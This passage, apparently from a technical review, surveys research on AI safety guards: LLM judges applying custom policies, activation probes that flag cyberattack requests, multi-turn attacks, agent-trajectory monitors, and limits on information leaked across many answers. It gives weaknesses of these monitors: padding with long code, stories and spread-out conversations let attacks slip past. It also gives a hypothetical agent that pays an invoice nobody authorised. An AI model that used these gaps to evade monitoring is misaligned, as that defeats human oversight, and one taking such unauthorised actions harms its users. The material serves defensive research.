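An operator can sometimes avoid guessing the motive by giving a reply that is acceptable either way. In a study with 480 participants, Zheng and colleagues found that general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. However, they measured how users felt about the replies, not how much harm the replies could do. A general reply would also be useless to the nurse, who needs the exact dose.

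### Model judges and new rules

A hospital could write its own safety policy and ask a language model to apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models used as judges would follow such instructions. Three were built specifically for safety evaluation.

The first test gave the judges explanations of unfamiliar terms. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts made no notable difference, so the gain came from the content of the explanations. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

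Those explanations clarify a prompt without changing its correct label, whereas the second test changed the policy and therefore some of the correct labels. One new policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another declared any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, so that even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" broke the rules. Under the new policies, more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual prompts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. When the judges were given no policy, their accuracy under the original rules changed by at most about two points, so they had hardly been relying on the written policy.

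The judges can follow unusual rules that don't conflict with their training. Most of them correctly applied a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but permitted under this policy. When Alloula and colleagues relabeled the classes in the two modified policies "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges followed the policy changes more than twice as well.

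Renaming the classes is an easy improvement, but an operator who writes a careful hospital policy may still get roughly the region that the judge learned in training. Alloula and colleagues also warn that a judge that adapts more readily is easier to mislead with false or irrelevant information.

### What a long input does to a probe

An unsafe region defined over activations can account for context without a written policy. At each layer, attention updates a token's vector using a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier tokens. The same question about a dose therefore produces different activations after a message about a patient than after a message about despair. A probe could in principle place the two cases on opposite sides of its boundary.

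The same mechanism makes the region less stable as the input grows. Attention computes its weights by applying softmax to relevance scores. If one earlier token has a score of 5 and n others have a score of 0, that token's weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n). With 100 other tokens this is 60%, and with a million it is 0.015%. Real models can give important tokens much higher scores, but long inputs may still shift the activations away from those used to fit the boundary.

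The probe also has to combine its scores for all the tokens. Suppose it gives 100 harmful tokens a score of 5 and 900,000 tokens of computer code a score of −1. The average is then almost exactly −1, which hides the harmful tokens. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for 100 tokens but 59% for 900,000.

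In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with software code to almost a million tokens.

In the table, the *attention probe* computes a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights. The *window probe* computes such an average for every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

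| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
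| Window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The window probe recovered nearly all the loss on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Conversations remained difficult to classify, even though the training data included attacks spread over several turns. The window probe missed about a quarter of these attacks. The linear probe with a running average missed far fewer, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. (Every figure in the last column is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably used only 61 conversations.) The window probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

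Kramár and colleagues used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The conversations might have been missed partly because a model's activations show little sign of harm when each message looks innocent. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that the signs grow clearer as the conversation goes on. They recorded activations from three open models under three kinds of multi-turn attack, and used the same method that gave the refusal direction to compute harm directions from harmful and harmless conversations.

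These directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better at late turns than at early ones. Removing the conversation history, or merging it into a single message, generally made the separation worse. The model's representation of harm therefore depends partly on the earlier turns, and these attacks don't seem to succeed by preventing the model from representing the harm. The directions for harm were only weakly aligned with those that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

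Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the later messages may simply have been more explicit. Their test was also fairly easy, because the harmless goals included questions such as "How do I cook a turkey in a roasting bag?" The harmful conversations came from attack programs and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so the directions may partly detect an attacker's style.

A guard needs to act early, when the separation is weakest. It would probably also need several boundaries, since the three kinds of attack produced quite different directions, and each direction generally worked best on the kind it came from.

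### Reading an agent's whole record

An AI agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. If a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may name the right company and amount and be unsafe only because the user never authorised it. Evaluators therefore need to judge the agent's *trajectory*, the full record of instructions, available tools, actions and results.

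Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, isolated this kind of harm with pairs of trajectories that had the same messages and final action and differed only in that one version left out some information from the description of the tool the agent used. Three guards scored the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance. A direction in the same guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the direction performed near chance, which is good evidence that it was detecting the mismatch between the action and its tool.

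This direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for openly harmful content, and each worked less well on the other kind of harm. So a guard trained only on harmful messages may miss unsafe actions, even if it reads activations.

Jiao and Anderson's detector feeds a whole trajectory into an unmodified language model and applies a linear probe to one layer. They tested it on six benchmarks and measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

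| Qwen3-4B | Best existing guard | Linear probe | Probe combining several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples from all six benchmarks | 62.3 | 80.7 | 86.2 |
| Tested benchmark left out of training | 61.1 | 62.6 | 65.7 |

The linear probe's lead over the existing guard, which was not retrained for either test, shrank from 18.4 points to 1.5 on an unfamiliar benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen, the probe scored 58.3 on unfamiliar benchmarks, below the guard. Each benchmark applies its own safety policy, so the probes probably learned much about those particular policies.

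The detector also evaluates complete trajectories, so by the time it runs, the agent has already paid the invoice. To prevent the payment, an operator would have to run the detector on the unfinished trajectory before each action, and its accuracy could differ there.

### Harm as information gained

Several permitted answers can together reveal something that a policy forbids. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines harm by how much a person learns about a forbidden question from a series of answers.

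Let A be the set of forbidden answers to the question. For each answer a, let p₀(a) be the person's belief in it beforehand, and pₕ(a) their belief after a history h of questions and replies. The *impermissible information leakage* is

Σ pₕ(a) ln(pₕ(a) / p₀(a)), summed over every a in A.

If someone's belief in the one forbidden answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6 ≈ 1.15. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is only about 0.02 because the person still has little confidence in the answer, even though the belief has grown by a larger factor. Becoming certain of an answer outside A doesn't count as leakage.

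The definition makes harm depend on what the reader already knows, which a region defined over single texts cannot do. But it leaves out what the reader intends, so telling someone in crisis a dose has zero leakage if they already know it.

A guard that alters or withholds answers meets Glukhov and colleagues' safety condition if the expected leakage stays below a limit, for every choice of k questions and every set of prior beliefs under consideration. If the guard keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most ε, their theorem bounds the total for k answers:

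total leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how strongly the replies depend on one another, given the person's prior beliefs. D is zero if the replies are independent or fully determined in that sense. Even then, a limit of 0.01 per answer allows a total of 1 over 100 answers, which is nearly as much as the jump from 25% to 90%.

To show that a guard can meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues describe one that returns the model's real answer with probability

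t = min(1, ε / L)

and an empty reply otherwise. L is the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. If L is 1.15 and the operator wants to keep ten answers within a total of 0.1, with D = 0, then ε is 0.01 and t is about 0.9%. An empty reply is useless, so the expected usefulness of each answer also falls to 0.9% of what it was.

A less crude guard might withhold less, but another of their theorems limits what an honest user can learn under any guard that meets the condition. The user can learn a lot only if their question has little to do with the forbidden ones, or if the answers mainly support permitted conclusions. For example, a toxicology student whose questions overlap with a poisoner's would get little help.

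Applying the guarantee to a real model would be very hard. Someone would have to list the forbidden questions and answers, and find L by considering every possible question and every prior belief. The operator would also have to know which answers reached the same person. Leakage is much easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the forbidden answer is known.

### How much of the setting to include

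A region defined over the text, the user and the whole history can match harm much more closely than a region defined over the text alone, but it is also much harder to verify. A probe's output depends on the context only through the large network beneath it, so a proof about the probe's flat boundary can't show whether the guard handles the context correctly.

More context doesn't help if it is false. Anyone can type "I'm a nurse", so the guard has only received more text. The error limit then applies to the dose question and the claim together. If 30% of the people who send both are in danger, the guard is wrong in at least 30% of those cases.

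An operator can avoid this problem by using a few facts from a more reliable source than the user. For example, the guard can look up whether the user is a nurse in a hospital's login system. The unsafe region then becomes a table, with a separate region of texts for each combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 regions, which a verifier could check one at a time. The same approach works for the invoice. "No payment without a recorded approval" is a decidable rule, so a monitor can enforce it exactly, just as it can enforce a ban on named actions.

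Many settings can't be reduced to such a table. No login system records whether a stranger asking about a dose is in danger. A guard has to infer that from the conversation, and the operator can only estimate how often the guard is wrong.
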